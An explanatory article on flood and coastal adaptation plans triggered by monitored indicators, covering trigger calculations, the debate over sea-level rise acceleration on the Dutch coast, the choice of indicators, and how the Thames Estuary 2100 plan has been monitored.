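# How adaptation plans triggered by monitored indicators have worked in flood and coastal management

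## What is a plan triggered by indicators, and how is it meant to work?

A plan triggered by indicators is a long-term plan in which authorities settle only the first measures in advance and make later ones depend on quantities they monitor. In flood and coastal management, these may be the mean sea level, the height of extreme tides, or how many times a year operators close a storm-surge barrier. Planners specify which values should trigger the next decision or works, and the later measures remain options until a reading comes near one of those values. Researchers call this adaptive planning, or planning by adaptation pathways. The plan for the Thames Estuary is an early example, and public bodies in the Netherlands, New Zealand and New York City were working on similar plans by the early 2010s.

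Water managers traditionally chose a fixed design, either for the future they thought most likely, often by extending past trends, or to perform acceptably in most of the futures they thought plausible. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, argued that either kind of plan is likely to fail if the future differs from the ones its designers had in mind. The Dutch scenarios they used ranged from 35 to 85 cm of sea-level rise by 2100, and from 12 to 24 million people, against a population of 16 million at the time. A dike sized for a 35 cm rise would be half a metre too low if the sea rose by 85 cm, while the extra height of one sized for 85 cm might be a large expense that proves unnecessary.

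Waiting doesn't work either, because large works take decades to plan and build. The compromise is to do now what makes sense in nearly any future, keep later options open, and agree in advance on what would show that it is time to use them.

### The terms, and the cycle they belong to

Terms vary in this field. An *indicator*, which many texts call a signpost, is a quantity measured repeatedly to check whether a plan's assumptions still hold. The *threshold*, also known as an adaptation tipping point, is the condition at which the present measure no longer meets its objective. A measure can pass its threshold without collapsing. For example, a wall that once kept out all but the 1-in-200-year flood and now lets in the 1-in-100-year flood has passed its threshold, even if it stands for another generation.

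*Lead time* is the number of years an authority needs to decide on, fund, permit and build a measure. The *trigger* is the indicator value at which the authority must decide on the next measure or start it, set early enough for the work to finish before the threshold is reached. A *signal* is an early value or finding that calls for attention but does not yet require action. In *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a study of coastal flooding in New Zealand, the signal gives advance warning of the trigger, and the trigger starts the change of course before the harmful threshold is reached. A *pathway* is the whole sequence of measures, each taking over when the one before it reaches its threshold.

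The cycle begins with an objective specific enough that planners can tell whether it has been missed. In an illustrative case set in the Rhine delta, Haasnoot and colleagues defined success as no floods for a hundred years, water shortages about as rare as at present (once in ten years), and no harm to nature. Without such an objective, planners cannot tell when a measure has stopped working, so they cannot identify a threshold.

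Next, planners work out how much change each measure can withstand. They first express this limit as a threshold, such as a number of centimetres of sea-level rise, and then use scenarios to estimate when it might be reached. Haasnoot and colleagues call the resulting date the measure's sell-by date. They ask only for a rough estimate, such as fifty years on average, forty at the earliest and sixty at the latest. When climate scientists revise their scenarios, the date changes but the threshold does not.

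Planners work backwards from the threshold to set a deadline for choosing the next measure. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018), a later paper on the Dutch case, describes this deadline as the time the threshold is reached minus the next measure's lead time. The lead time depends partly on the new measure and partly on the existing works, which builders may have to clear away or may be able to add to. Two possible next measures can therefore have different deadlines, and planners must decide first on the one with the longer lead time.

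Then comes the choice of indicators, and here there is a real trade-off. Sea level lies close to the cause of the trouble and tends to show a change earlier. Flood damage lies close to what people care about, and so is more persuasive to those who must pay, but it also depends on building, population and luck. The 2018 paper recommends a mixture, and judges each candidate by whether staff can measure it, whether it gives warning in time, whether it avoids false and missed alarms, whether it convinces, and whether it connects to an institution able to act. (How early a trend can stand out from year-to-year noise is a statistical problem in its own right.)

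After that, the authority carries out the first measures, holds back the later ones, and keeps monitoring the indicators. A weak signal may justify only a study or preparatory work. When the indicator reaches the trigger, the authority chooses and starts the next measure, then repeats the process with a new threshold, a new lead time and perhaps different indicators.

Planners usually draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map, with a line for each measure and stations where they can switch to another. In Haasnoot and colleagues' invented example, existing policy begins to miss its targets after four years. One option then works for only about five more years before another switch is needed. A second lasts the century in all but one scenario, and two others last the century in every scenario. The map also shows which choices rule out others. At Lake IJsselmeer, the large Dutch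 freshwater lake, engineers could let the water level rise with the sea and raise the dikes to match, so that the lake still drains by gravity, or they could hold the level down with very large pumps. If they choose the pumps, they can no longer raise the lake to store more fresh water for droughts.

### A wall with a twenty-year replacement

Suppose that a sea wall meets its standard until the sea has risen 40 cm from its level today. The sea is rising 5 mm a year, and a replacement takes 20 years from the decision to the finished structure. During those 20 years the sea will rise another 10 cm, so the decision has to come 10 cm before the threshold:

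trigger = threshold − (lead time × rate of rise)

trigger = 40 cm − (20 years × 0.5 cm a year) = 30 cm

At the present rate, the sea will reach the 30 cm trigger in sixty years and 40 cm in eighty, just as the new wall is ready. If the rate doubles to 10 mm a year, the sea will rise from 30 cm to 40 cm in 10 years, but replacing the wall takes 20. The new wall will be ready when the sea is at 50 cm, after the town has spent a decade behind a wall below its standard. For the faster rate, the trigger should have been 40 − (20 × 1.0) = 20 cm.

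| Trigger | Sea rises 5 mm a year | Sea rises 10 mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 20 years left; new wall on time | 10 years left; new wall 10 years late |
| 20 cm | 40 years left; new wall 20 years early | 20 years left; new wall on time |

If the town chooses 20 cm to be safe and the sea keeps rising at the slower rate, the town pays for its new wall two decades before it needs one, as the lower left cell shows. The formula still requires a forecast, but only for the lead time instead of the whole century. That is a large gain, but a wrong rate still gives a wrong trigger, so the town has to track the rate of rise as well as the level, and recalculate. Even then, the wall may be late. If the rate doubles halfway through construction, the sea passes 40 cm after fifteen years, five years before the wall is finished, even though the town set the trigger correctly for the earlier rate and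 started on time.

A measure that takes less time to build can be triggered later. If the town could raise the existing wall in 8 years, the trigger would be 36 cm at the slower rate and 32 cm at the faster one. A council that discovers the acceleration at 30 cm would be too late to complete a full replacement on schedule, but could still raise the wall in time. This is the main reason to keep small, fast options available, even where a single large structure would be cheaper per centimetre of protection.

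### Where the method came from

The practice of watching for signs that a plan's assumptions are failing comes from military planning. RAND, an American research institute, developed it for the United States Army around the end of the Cold War, when forecasts that extended current trends were no longer much use. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out five steps: list the assumptions a plan rests on, find those that could fail within the planning period, define signposts for them, act to make the assumptions hold (or fail, where that would be better), and prepare for their failure. It defines a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. Later writers used "signpost" only for the quantity being monitored and treated its critical value separately.

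Dewar and colleagues also considered lead time, but did not calculate it. For any protective action, they asked whether planners would be warned that the assumption was failing early enough for the action to take effect. If so, the planners could wait. If no warning was likely, they asked whether planners could act quickly enough after the failure. If not, planners were to consider acting in the near term. The same reasoning applies on a coast. Monitoring may be the wrong tool where the lead time is very long and acting late would be disastrous, and Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 paper that waiting for a signal can sometimes be too risky.

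A few years later, RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) extended the approach from army plans to public policy. It attached triggers to contingency plans and added limits beyond which the whole policy would need reassessment. Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001) argued more generally that policies should be adaptive, because it may be impossible to design one static policy that performs well in every plausible future, and new information will probably resolve the uncertainties over time.

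The idea of a threshold came from Dutch water management. Climate studies usually start with scenarios and work out their effects. In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change and sea level*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) instead asked how much change existing Dutch arrangements for flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour could bear before they stopped meeting their objectives. They found that climate change and sea-level rise posed a greater threat to the fresh water supply in the west of the country than to flood safety. Policymakers also found it useful to have uncertainty expressed as the number of years present policy would keep working.

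In 2013, Haasnoot and colleagues combined the two traditions, taking signposts, triggers and contingency actions from RAND's and thresholds and the map of action sequences from the Dutch one. They tried the combination on a simplified version of the IJsselmeer problem and estimated that current policy would be adequate for about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about 10. They called this a first tentative test. The test shows that analysts can draw up such a plan, but not that an authority can carry one out over several decades.

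### Scheduled reviews and binding triggers

A trigger value does not by itself oblige anyone to act. Haasnoot and colleagues noted in 2018 that decision-makers can let the date pass and accept that the plan will miss its objective until the next measure is in place. How much a trigger matters therefore depends on what commits decision-makers to act on it. Two other arrangements are easily confused with a trigger or with each other.

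A *scheduled review* is a reassessment at fixed intervals, whatever the indicators show. The Delta Programme, the Dutch national programme for flood safety and fresh water, updates its plans every six years, and some of the people it consulted saw little need for a separate system of signals. One argument for their view is that reviewers can consider things that no gauge records, such as a new technology or a change in what the public will tolerate. But the sea can reach a trigger between reviews. Suppose the town with the wall holds a review every ten years and finds the sea at 29 cm, 1 cm below the trigger. By the next review it stands at 34 cm, which leaves 12 years for a job that takes 20. A review protects the town only if the reviewers check whether the sea will reach the trigger before the next one.

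When a *binding trigger* is crossed, a legal or financial consequence follows without a new political decision. For example, an authority may become obliged to strengthen a dike, or money already set aside may be released. The authority can't put off acting, but it must also act on a false alarm or in pursuit of an objective that people no longer share, so planners have to be much surer of the trigger value. Most triggers in the planning literature are weaker than this and mark a value at which somebody ought to decide.

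### Four tests

To judge whether such a plan has worked, we can ask the same four questions about the Thames, the Netherlands, New Zealand, New York and the harder cases on other coasts. Did the responsible bodies keep up the monitoring? Did they state a trigger in numbers? Did the indicator reach the trigger? Did action follow that would not have happened anyway?

Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* that everyone benefits from what monitoring teaches, but individual organisations have to pay for collecting the data for decades. Changing the indicators too often makes the staff who supply the figures cynical, while never changing them can turn the reports into a routine from which nobody learns. A plan may also list a dozen indicators without setting the value at which any of them triggers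 action, and then people can argue indefinitely about whether it is time to act.

At the present rate, the indicator would take sixty years to reach its trigger, so the wall's owners should expect it not to have done so after ten or fifteen. That would not mean the plan had failed, but the most important part of the plan would still be untested.

The last question, whether the reading influenced the works, is the hardest to answer. Governments raise dikes after floods, before elections and when old structures wear out, with or without indicators, so a reading that coincides with the works may have had no influence on them. Hermans and colleagues also cite research suggesting that authorities often leave adaptation plans unimplemented, or carry out only the smaller, incremental measures, which are the most likely to have happened anyway. Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that following one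 plan over time cannot prove a planning method unless there is "a competing parallel plan". No estuary has an identical counterpart managed without indicators, so the evidence is circumstantial, such as a decision document that gives the reading as its reason, or works that start earlier or later than scheduled because of what the monitoring found.

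## Can indicators give warning in time?

The town with the sea wall needed two figures: the height of the sea and the speed at which it was rising. A tide gauge measures the height fairly directly, but the speed takes decades to establish, and without it the town cannot tell how much warning it has. In the southern North Sea, six gauges along the Dutch coast have recorded sea level almost continuously since at least 1890. Even so, researchers have disagreed for more than ten years about whether the rise has accelerated, and those who agree that it has give different dates.

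### Why a faster rise is hard to see

In a shallow sea the wind can hold water against the coast or push it away, so the average level varies a good deal from year to year. Steffelbauer, Riva and colleagues warn in *Evidence of regional sea-level rise acceleration for the North Sea* (2022) that these swings produce trends lasting several years and easily ten times as steep as the worldwide rise. Keizer, Le Bars and colleagues found in *The acceleration of sea-level rise along the coast of the Netherlands* (2023) that slower changes in the wind also raise or lower the Dutch sea level by about 1 cm over periods of two to five decades.

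Mean sea level also rises and falls over 18.6 years as the tilt of the moon's orbit relative to the Earth's equator changes. Baart, van Gelder and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of the 18.6-year lunar nodal cycle on regional sea-level rise*, put the median amplitude worldwide, from the middle of the cycle to its crest, at 2.2 cm. For the Dutch coast, Keizer and colleagues' best model gives about 1.45 cm. At that amplitude, the cycle alone raises the sea 2.9 cm from trough to crest in 9.3 years, or about 3 mm a year, which is faster than the long-term rise for most of the twentieth century. If the underlying rise is 1.7 mm a year, an analyst with data from only the upward half of the cycle will find a rise of nearly 5 mm a year, while data from only the downward half will show the sea falling. Baart and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated Dutch sea-level rise because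 it ignored the cycle.

Specialists also disagree on how to remove the nodal cycle. Woodworth (2012), in *A note on the nodal tide in sea level records*, recommended correcting records from tidal theory instead of fitting a cycle to each one, because many records are hardly longer than the cycle. Keizer and colleagues tried the theoretical correction, but its amplitude on the Dutch coast is only 0.54 cm and much of the oscillation remained in the data, so they fitted the cycle instead. Bult and Le Bars (2024), in *The Effect of the 18.6-Year Lunar Nodal Cycle on Steric Sea Level*, suggest that this mismatch arises because the cycle probably alters how strongly the tides mix the ocean, which changes the volume of the upper 400 metres of water.

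The Delft team behind the Steffelbauer paper also examined how long a record must be. In a conference summary, *Evidence of acceleration in sea-level rise for the North Sea*, Riva, Steffelbauer and colleagues (2022) reported that the rate had changed in the early 1990s, and that this finding holds provided the record starts before 1970 and ends after 2015, a span of at least 45 years. Readings from a gauge installed in 1980 would start too late, and even a ninety-year record would be inadequate if it ended in 2010. The change therefore could not be reliably detected until more than two decades after it happened.

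The delay had only a small effect, because a rate about 1 mm a year higher adds about 2.5 cm of rise over 25 years. For the wall with a threshold of 40 cm and a lead time of 20 years, a change from 1.7 to 2.7 mm a year lowers the trigger from 36.6 cm to 34.6 cm. A larger acceleration would be detected sooner, but it would also reduce the town's margin faster.

### The dispute over the Dutch coast

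Allowing for the 18.6-year cycle makes an acceleration in sea-level rise easier to detect, but Baart and colleagues did so and still found no significant one. Ten years later, the Delft team found one in the 1919–2018 records of eight gauges, seven Dutch and one German. They used an unobserved components model, which treats a record as the sum of parts that nobody can measure separately, such as a trend and a cycle. The records had a common break in the early 1990s, when the average rise increased from 1.7 ± 0.3 to 2.7 ± 0.4 mm a year.

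Keizer and colleagues objected that acceleration was built into the model from the beginning, because the rise could not be slower after the break than before it. They averaged the records from the six Dutch gauges from 1890 to 2021 and fitted a flexible curve that could show the rise either speeding up or slowing down. They repeated the fit allowing for the 18.6-year cycle, and then for both the cycle and the wind. Each time they compared the rise in 2000–2019 with the rise in 1900–1919, and calculated how often chance would produce a difference that large if the true rate had never changed.

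| Influences the model allows for | Average uncertainty in the rate | Probability of the difference arising by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 mm a year | 23% |
| 18.6-year cycle | 0.29 mm a year | 15% |
| 18.6-year cycle and local wind | 0.25 mm a year | under 1% |

Every row uses the same gauges and years. By the usual 5% standard, an analyst would report a clear acceleration between these two periods only if they included the wind. In the version with wind, the sea rose 1.7 mm a year in 1900–1919, 1.5 mm in 1940–1959 and 2.9 mm in 2000–2019 (range 2.4 to 3.5 mm). Keizer and colleagues date the start of the acceleration to the 1960s.

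Much of this apparent thirty-year disagreement with the Delft team comes from the methods. A line with a single break puts the whole change on one date. Keizer and colleagues made their curve about as smooth as a 30-year average, which spreads a change over decades. They estimate the rate at 1.5 mm a year in 1975 and 2.8 mm in 2000, so most of the increase falls in the 25 years around the Delft team's break.

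Voortman (2023), in *Robust validation of trends and cycles in sea level and tidal amplitude*, disagreed with both groups. He tested six Dutch gauges separately and found no significant acceleration up to 2021. The whole Keizer team and one more colleague replied in the same journal (Le Bars, de Valk and colleagues, 2025), arguing that his tests were too weak to detect one. Voortman had adjusted for running six tests by lowering the significance threshold for each gauge from 5% to about 0.8%, and a single gauge is noisier than an average of six. They also found errors in his data. For instance, his series for Vlissingen contained an artificial drop of 3 cm, caused by the 2005 change in the Dutch national reference level, which is more than the whole extra rise since the early 1990s.

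Le Bars and colleagues were defending their own result, but the errors they list are specific, and anyone with the gauge records can check them. The evidence now favours an acceleration. The present rate is less certain, because any such estimate is weakest at the end of the record, where there are no later readings to constrain it. Keizer and colleagues say that their method cannot establish whether the acceleration continued after 2000. If the rate stayed at its level in 2000, the sea would rise 28 cm over the century. If the rate kept growing as it had since 1975, the rise would be 50 cm. They call both figures crude. A planner would want to know which is closer, but that can't yet be determined from the gauge records.

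If an authority had promised to act when the acceleration became statistically significant, competent analysts would have given it contradictory advice, much of it based on data from the same gauges.

### Five criteria for an indicator

Planners can monitor indicators other than sea level. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) lists five criteria for comparing them: measurability, timeliness, reliability, convincibility and institutional connectivity. People are more likely to be convinced by a figure that matches what they have seen and comes from a source they trust. Institutional connectivity requires an indicator to suit how the responsible organisation makes decisions.

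The number of alarms for closing the Dutch storm-surge barriers does well on most of these. Operators can log every alarm. Alarms come more often than closures, so Haasnoot and colleagues expect them to give an earlier signal. An alarm is a definite event that needs no statistics to explain, and the regional programme for the Rotterdam area, whose strategy depends on the barriers, is among the bodies responsible for the figures. Reliability is the weak point. A stormy winter raises the count without any lasting change in the sea, and so would a decision to close the barriers at a lower water level. (The Thames plan, which also follows barrier closures, has the same problem.)

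Flood damage is a poor early warning, although it is persuasive because insurers and governments can add up the losses and the bodies that build defences are accountable for them. A well-defended coast may go for decades without serious damage and then suffer a great deal in one night. By then it is too late for a warning, and a single disaster is poor evidence of a trend. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore recommend using proxies for rare extremes, such as a river's average flow instead of its highest floods. A proxy gives earlier evidence, but planners must then persuade people that the average is related to the flood they fear.

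### Why small floods give earlier warning

In a 2018 study of coastal flooding in New Zealand, Stephens, Bell and Lawrence proposed another way round the problem, counting how often the sea exceeds a set level within a fixed period. The level can be quite low, such as one that wets a coastal road.

A doubling in flood frequency is much easier to detect within a decade when the floods are common than when they are rare. Suppose the sea floods a quay five times a year on average, and a rise in mean sea level doubles this to ten. Over ten years the harbour master would count about 100 floods instead of 50, a difference that chance would almost never produce. If a once-in-a-hundred-years flood also became twice as frequent, the chance of a decade without one would drop from 90% to 82%. Most towns would see no such flood in either case, so they would learn almost nothing from its absence.

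Even when floods are frequent, the town has to choose between a quick warning and a reliable one. If it raises the alarm after any year with ten or more floods on the quay, it will raise a false alarm in about 3% of years when the average number of floods hasn't changed. Once the average has doubled, it will miss the change in 46% of years. If it waits for 37 or more floods in five years, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 1.5% and the chance of a missed change to 2.4%, but collecting the evidence takes five years. These figures assume that floods arrive independently, but storms tend to come in groups, which makes both kinds of error more common.

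The moon's 18.6-year nodal cycle also affects flood counts. *Tide Gauge Records Show That the 18.61‐Year Nodal Tidal Cycle Can Change High Water Levels by up to 30 cm*, a study of 574 gauges worldwide, found the largest effect in the Gulf of Tonkin, the English Channel and the Bristol Channel. On those coasts, the number of small floods can rise for about nine years and then fall, with no lasting change in the sea. A ten-year count covers about half a cycle, so it could raise a false alarm in the rising half or hide a real change in the falling half. The town would have to correct for the cycle or wait for a full one to pass.

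### Testing the monitoring in advance

Planners can test how reliable an indicator is without waiting decades for observations. They can generate many artificial records, some with a stable climate and some with a changing one, and run the same statistical test on each. Because they know which records contain a change, they can count the false alarms and the missed changes.

Haasnoot and colleagues report such simulations for the Dutch programme, using a scenario with 4 °C of warming by 2100. In half of the artificial records, a trend in the precipitation deficit, the shortfall of rain against evaporation, became significant at the 5% level between about 2025 and 2035. Average summer river flow took until 2035–2045, and sea level gave a signal by 2035 on average. Slower warming would delay these signals. An authority that lowers its standard of proof gets an earlier signal but more false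 alarms, and the simulations do not show whether late signals or false alarms matter more. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore suggest grading signals by significance level instead of choosing one cut-off: strong below 5%, moderate from 5 to 15%, and weak up to 25%. A weak signal is a poor basis for building a dike, since a single test at the 25% level would give a false alarm in up to a quarter of cases where nothing had changed, and repeating the test every year adds to the risk.

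Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, extended the idea from single indicators to the whole set. They judge a system by its relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. Broadly, the indicators should matter to the plan, change enough to be seen through the noise, together cover what could go wrong, and include nothing superfluous. To test this, they combined stochastic modelling, which supplies the random variation within one possible future, with exploratory modelling, which repeats the exercise under many different assumptions about which future is coming. Testing many futures matters because an indicator that works well in one can fail in another, which a single scenario would not reveal. The method offers a way to find weak indicators before anyone relies on them, but the demonstration, a flood protection policy on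 the Niger River, was hypothetical, so it can't establish how often real monitoring systems go wrong.

### Technical and political indicators

Simulation can help answer questions such as how much the flow of the Rhine must fall before a reservoir runs short, but it can't settle how many shortages farmers should accept. Hermans and colleagues encountered this distinction when they tried to attach triggers to the Dutch plan for fresh water from Lake IJsselmeer. In 2014 they interviewed six people from the national water agency, the Delta Programme, two regional water authorities, a nature organisation and a farmers' organisation. Most could readily name the assumptions that worried them, but hardly any could turn those assumptions into numbers.

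Technical indicators test whether the plan's assumptions about climate and water still hold. Finding a sound value for one takes models and specialist study, and the interviewees did not have one to hand. They were reluctant to set exact values for political indicators, which concern what people will accept. One trigger on the list was that supply from the lake "frequently" falls short of the region's requirements. To use it, somebody must first decide how much water the region is entitled to and how often is too often, and an official who writes that down loses room to negotiate. The few exact political values were ones that government had already agreed, such as a 20 cm reserve of fresh water in the lake, or ones that an interest group proposed for its own cause. The nature organisation, for example, said that "if you notice a decline, you are already too late", so it wanted no decline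 in species at all.

Hermans and colleagues conclude that researchers and agency specialists should settle the technical values, and elected or accountable decision-makers the political ones. More years of data will narrow the uncertainty about a river's flow, but the parties will still have to agree on what "frequently" means. If they leave that argument until the shortages arrive, it will take up part of the lead time. Six interviews about one lake are weak evidence of how common this problem is, though the incentive to stay vague would exist almost anywhere.

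### Acting before the signal is certain

Monitoring can seem useless for the largest works because these delays add to the lead time. Detecting a change reliably with the Dutch gauges took more than twenty years, and Haasnoot and colleagues allow 20 to 30 years to put some flood defences in place. An authority that waited for proof before starting to build could finish half a century after the change began.

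That objection holds against anyone who relies on local measurements alone, but planners have other evidence. Keizer and colleagues already had physical reasons to expect an acceleration when they looked for one. Water expands as it warms and melting ice adds to it, and both affect the North Sea, although Greenland's melting contributes less there than to the global average. Global sea level, which is easier to separate from local weather, has also been rising faster since the 1960s. So when Baart and colleagues found no significant acceleration in 2012, a planner had good grounds to treat the acceleration as not yet visible rather than absent. Haasnoot and colleagues apply the same reasoning to large works. When projections support a weak signal and the lead time is 20 to 30 years, they accept that an authority may decide to go ahead if the risk of waiting is too high.

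Using projections to set a trigger brings back some of the uncertainty that monitoring was meant to remove. For IJmuiden, on the Dutch coast, Le Bars and colleagues cite a projection of sea level rise with a 90% range of 1.8 to 7.7 mm a year for a single low-emissions scenario. For the wall with a 20-year lead time, the trigger would be 36.4 cm at the slow end of that range and 24.6 cm at the fast end. Using the range measured for 2000–2019 would narrow the trigger to between 33 and 35 cm, but only if the sea keeps rising as it did in those years, which the gauges can't establish.

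The longer the works take, therefore, the less an authority can rely on measurements when deciding to start them. It can wait for strong evidence before raising a wall if the work takes eight years, but for a barrier that takes thirty, it may have to commit largely on the basis of projections. It can then use gauge readings to check whether it chose the right size.

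## Has the Thames Estuary been monitored as promised?

London depends on the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river at Woolwich that has operated since 1982. It is part of a 330 km system of flood walls, embankments, smaller barriers and pumping stations. The main danger is a storm that pushes extra water from the North Sea into the estuary at high tide.

The Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, which the British government approved in 2012, sets out how the Environment Agency (the public body that manages flood risk in England) and its partners intend to keep this system adequate to the end of the century. The agency assumed that the sea would rise 90 cm by 2100, but designed the plan so that it could be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 m. It put two accounts of its monitoring online on the same day. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) summarises the five-year review of 2016, and a second document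 with the same main title, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), gives the main findings of the ten-year monitoring review.

### What the agency promised

The Barrier and the walls downstream of it, towards the sea, must be higher than the worst storm tide they are meant to stop. For central London, that is a tide with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year. The walls upstream only have to hold back ordinary high tides, because operators close the Barrier when they forecast a tide that would overtop those walls. As the sea rises, the Barrier and the downstream walls become too low, and operators have to close the Barrier more often to stop tides overtopping the upstream walls.

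The agency originally set four deadlines:

| Works | Original deadline |
|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 |
| Upgrade or replace the Barrier, and raise the downstream defences again | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream defences again | 2100 |

When reviewers find that the sea is rising faster or more slowly than expected, they move the dates and leave the heights alone. (The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the dates it has since changed.)

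The agency promised to monitor ten indicators so it could decide whether to move a date. In 2016 these were sea level, peak surge, peak river flows, the condition of the defences, the operation of the barriers, development, erosion and deposition, habitat, land-use planning, and public and institutional attitudes to flood risk. It checks them against the plan's predictions every five years. Every ten years it also reworks the costs and benefits and revises the recommendations. Neither of the agency's accounts describes an indicator reading that would require anyone to start building.

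### Were the reviews on time, complete and public?

| Round | Year the agency gave for it | Published | What the agency has put online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year review | 2015 | 2016 | Non-technical summary, on GOV.UK since February 2021 |
| Ten-year monitoring review | 2020 | February 2021 | Main findings; the technical report is available on request |
| Fifteen-year monitoring review | 2025 | August 2026 | Non-technical summary |

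All three monitoring rounds came out a little late by the agency's own calendar, but early if counted from the plan's approval in 2012. The delays matter little for a plan of this length, since at the recent rate the sea rises only about 2 mm in seven months. The agency had announced the full update of the plan that followed the ten-year monitoring for 2022, but published it in April 2023.

The first round of monitoring had large gaps. In 2016 the agency had no data on waves, which affect how high a wall has to be, and little information on recent erosion. It could not measure the mudflats and saltmarsh accurately. It relied on a national survey for public attitudes, which it admitted might not represent people on the Thames. It had proposed a method for monitoring land-use planning but had no results. The agency had the data it needed for the other five of its ten indicators, including sea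 level, river flows and the Barrier, which matter most for the deadlines. It concluded that the estuary was changing broadly as predicted and did not change the deadlines.

By 2021 the agency had filled several of these gaps. Aerial surveys had measured the habitats, and the agency had divided the ten indicators into 27 sub-indicators. The Met Office, the national weather service, reviewed the findings on sea level, extreme water levels and river flows, and the University of Southampton analysed the tide-gauge records. But the agency was still studying how much to allow for extreme waves, and the published findings contain no measurements of them.

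The agency had also changed some of the indicators. "Peak surge level" became "extreme water levels", and the ninth indicator, previously about land-use planning, became "social, cultural and commercial value". For the ninth, it counted features including 380 pubs, 66 theatres, 547 places of worship and some 4,000 listed buildings. These counts give later reviewers a baseline, but the agency published no thresholds for pubs or theatres that would lead it to reconsider the plan. Anyone comparing the two rounds has to check that they measured the same thing, though one revision in ten years is far from the constant change that Hermans and colleagues warned against.

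An outsider would struggle to check whether the Environment Agency is judging the estuary by the standards it first set, because that requires two documents the agency supplies only on request. One is the technical report, which contains the 27 sub-indicators. The public version of 2021 covers only the ten main indicators. The other is the original plan of 2012, which has to be requested by email, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), the web page that collects the plan's documents.

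The agency added the summary of the fifteen-year review to the same page on 6 August 2026. The new figures replace those of 2021 where they differ. The review was the first round after 2025, the year from which the agency had said it could update its model of habitat losses.

### What the agency found in 2021

The Environment Agency reported that the sea at Southend-on-Sea, near the mouth of the estuary, rose about 15 cm relative to the land between 1911 and 2018, an average of 1.4 mm a year. From 1990 to 2018 it rose 3.6 mm a year.

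Five years earlier, the agency had given a rate of about 4.5 mm a year for 1999–2014. The difference between the two recent figures is not good evidence that the rise has slowed, because the earlier one covers only fifteen years, too few to average out the weather and the 18.6-year tidal cycle. The later figure is the better guide because it covers 28 years and comes from an analysis designed to separate the long-term rise from weather and tidal cycles.

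Rates differ at other gauges on the river. The Insurer's *River Thames shows “clear influences of climate change”*, a trade-press account of a Zoological Society of London report, gives 4.26 mm a year for 1990–2018 at Silvertown, close to the Barrier. For the town with a 40 cm threshold and a 20-year lead time, using Silvertown's rate instead of Southend's would lower the trigger from 32.8 cm to 31.5 cm, so the choice of gauge matters less than the choice of projection.

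The agency found that the recent rate of sea level rise was similar to the projections in the original plan and to the highest scenario in the UK's official 2018 climate projections. Under that scenario, the sea at Southend rises 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100. At 3.6 mm a year, it had risen about 10 cm by 2018, which leaves 105 cm for the next 82 years, or nearly 13 mm a year. Because most of the rise is still to come, agreement with the high scenario so far is weak evidence about the rest of the century. The agency also warned against assuming that the sea would continue to follow the projections.

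The agency's main published findings do not include an observed trend in extreme water levels. In 2016 the agency found no trend in the highest surges. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) quotes someone who worked on the new analysis as saying that faster sea-level rise was "driving an increase in the number of extreme water levels". Both findings can be true, because a higher average sea level lifts more tides past a fixed mark even if storms grow no stronger.

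River flows were harder to interpret. Over the previous 30 years, 93% of the flow measures the agency analysed had increased, but it could not tell whether this was a lasting change or natural variation. The persistent short-term increases it could identify were mostly in low flows, such as those of summer, which don't cause floods. Records of 50 years or more showed persistent changes in about a third of cases, some upwards and some downwards. The agency attributed most of these to weirs, changes in land use and other human activity.

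#### The defences missed their target

The condition of the defences is one of the few indicators with a numerical standard. Inspectors grade each wall and embankment from 1 (very good) to 5 (very poor). The agency wanted at least 98% of the defences to meet their required condition. In 2021 the figure was 97.5%, down from 98.6% at the five-year review.

Out of just over 3,000 defences, that is a shortfall of about 15 walls and embankments. Part of the fall may also come from how the agency counted. In 2016 it cited about 3,800 defences and measured how many were in "fair or good" condition, whereas the 2021 figure covers only fixed defences and compares each with its own target. The standard had also become stricter, and the 2021 result would have met the 97% required at the time of the five-year review.

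The Environment Agency suggested that the defences might be wearing out faster than it had assumed, probably because of both their age and the changing climate. However, on the web page that introduces the reviews, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* (2021), it stated as a confirmed finding that defences were deteriorating faster due to climate change, and did not mention age.

The agency promised to prioritise substandard defences in its repair programme, which ran until March 2025. But it maintains only 12% of the defences by number (39% by length), and the rest belong to local councils, businesses and other landowners. In London, an 1879 Act allows it to repair a neglected wall itself and bill the owner. Outside London, it has no express power to make an owner do the work. So when an indicator falls below its standard, the agency can often only try to persuade the owner to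 repair the defence.

#### More people, and better records

| | 2009 | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the plan's area | 1.25 million | 1.34 million | 1.42 million |
| Homes | 500,000 | 551,000 | 586,000 |
| Value of homes | £200 billion | £275 billion | £321 billion |
| Commercial properties | 40,000 | 40,500 | 55,640 |

The population grew by 14% and the number of homes by 17%. The plan had assumed that both would increase. Recorded commercial property rose by 39% over the whole period, nearly all of it after 2014, but the agency attributed much of this rise to new datasets that classified many previously unclassified buildings as commercial. It did not separate real growth from the newly classified buildings, so it is impossible to tell from the indicator how much more business was at risk. The count of boat passengers on the river also mixes real growth with changes in measurement.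 It rose from 1.57 million in 2000/01 to 10.01 million in 2017/18, partly because Transport for London had improved its counting and added the Woolwich Ferry.

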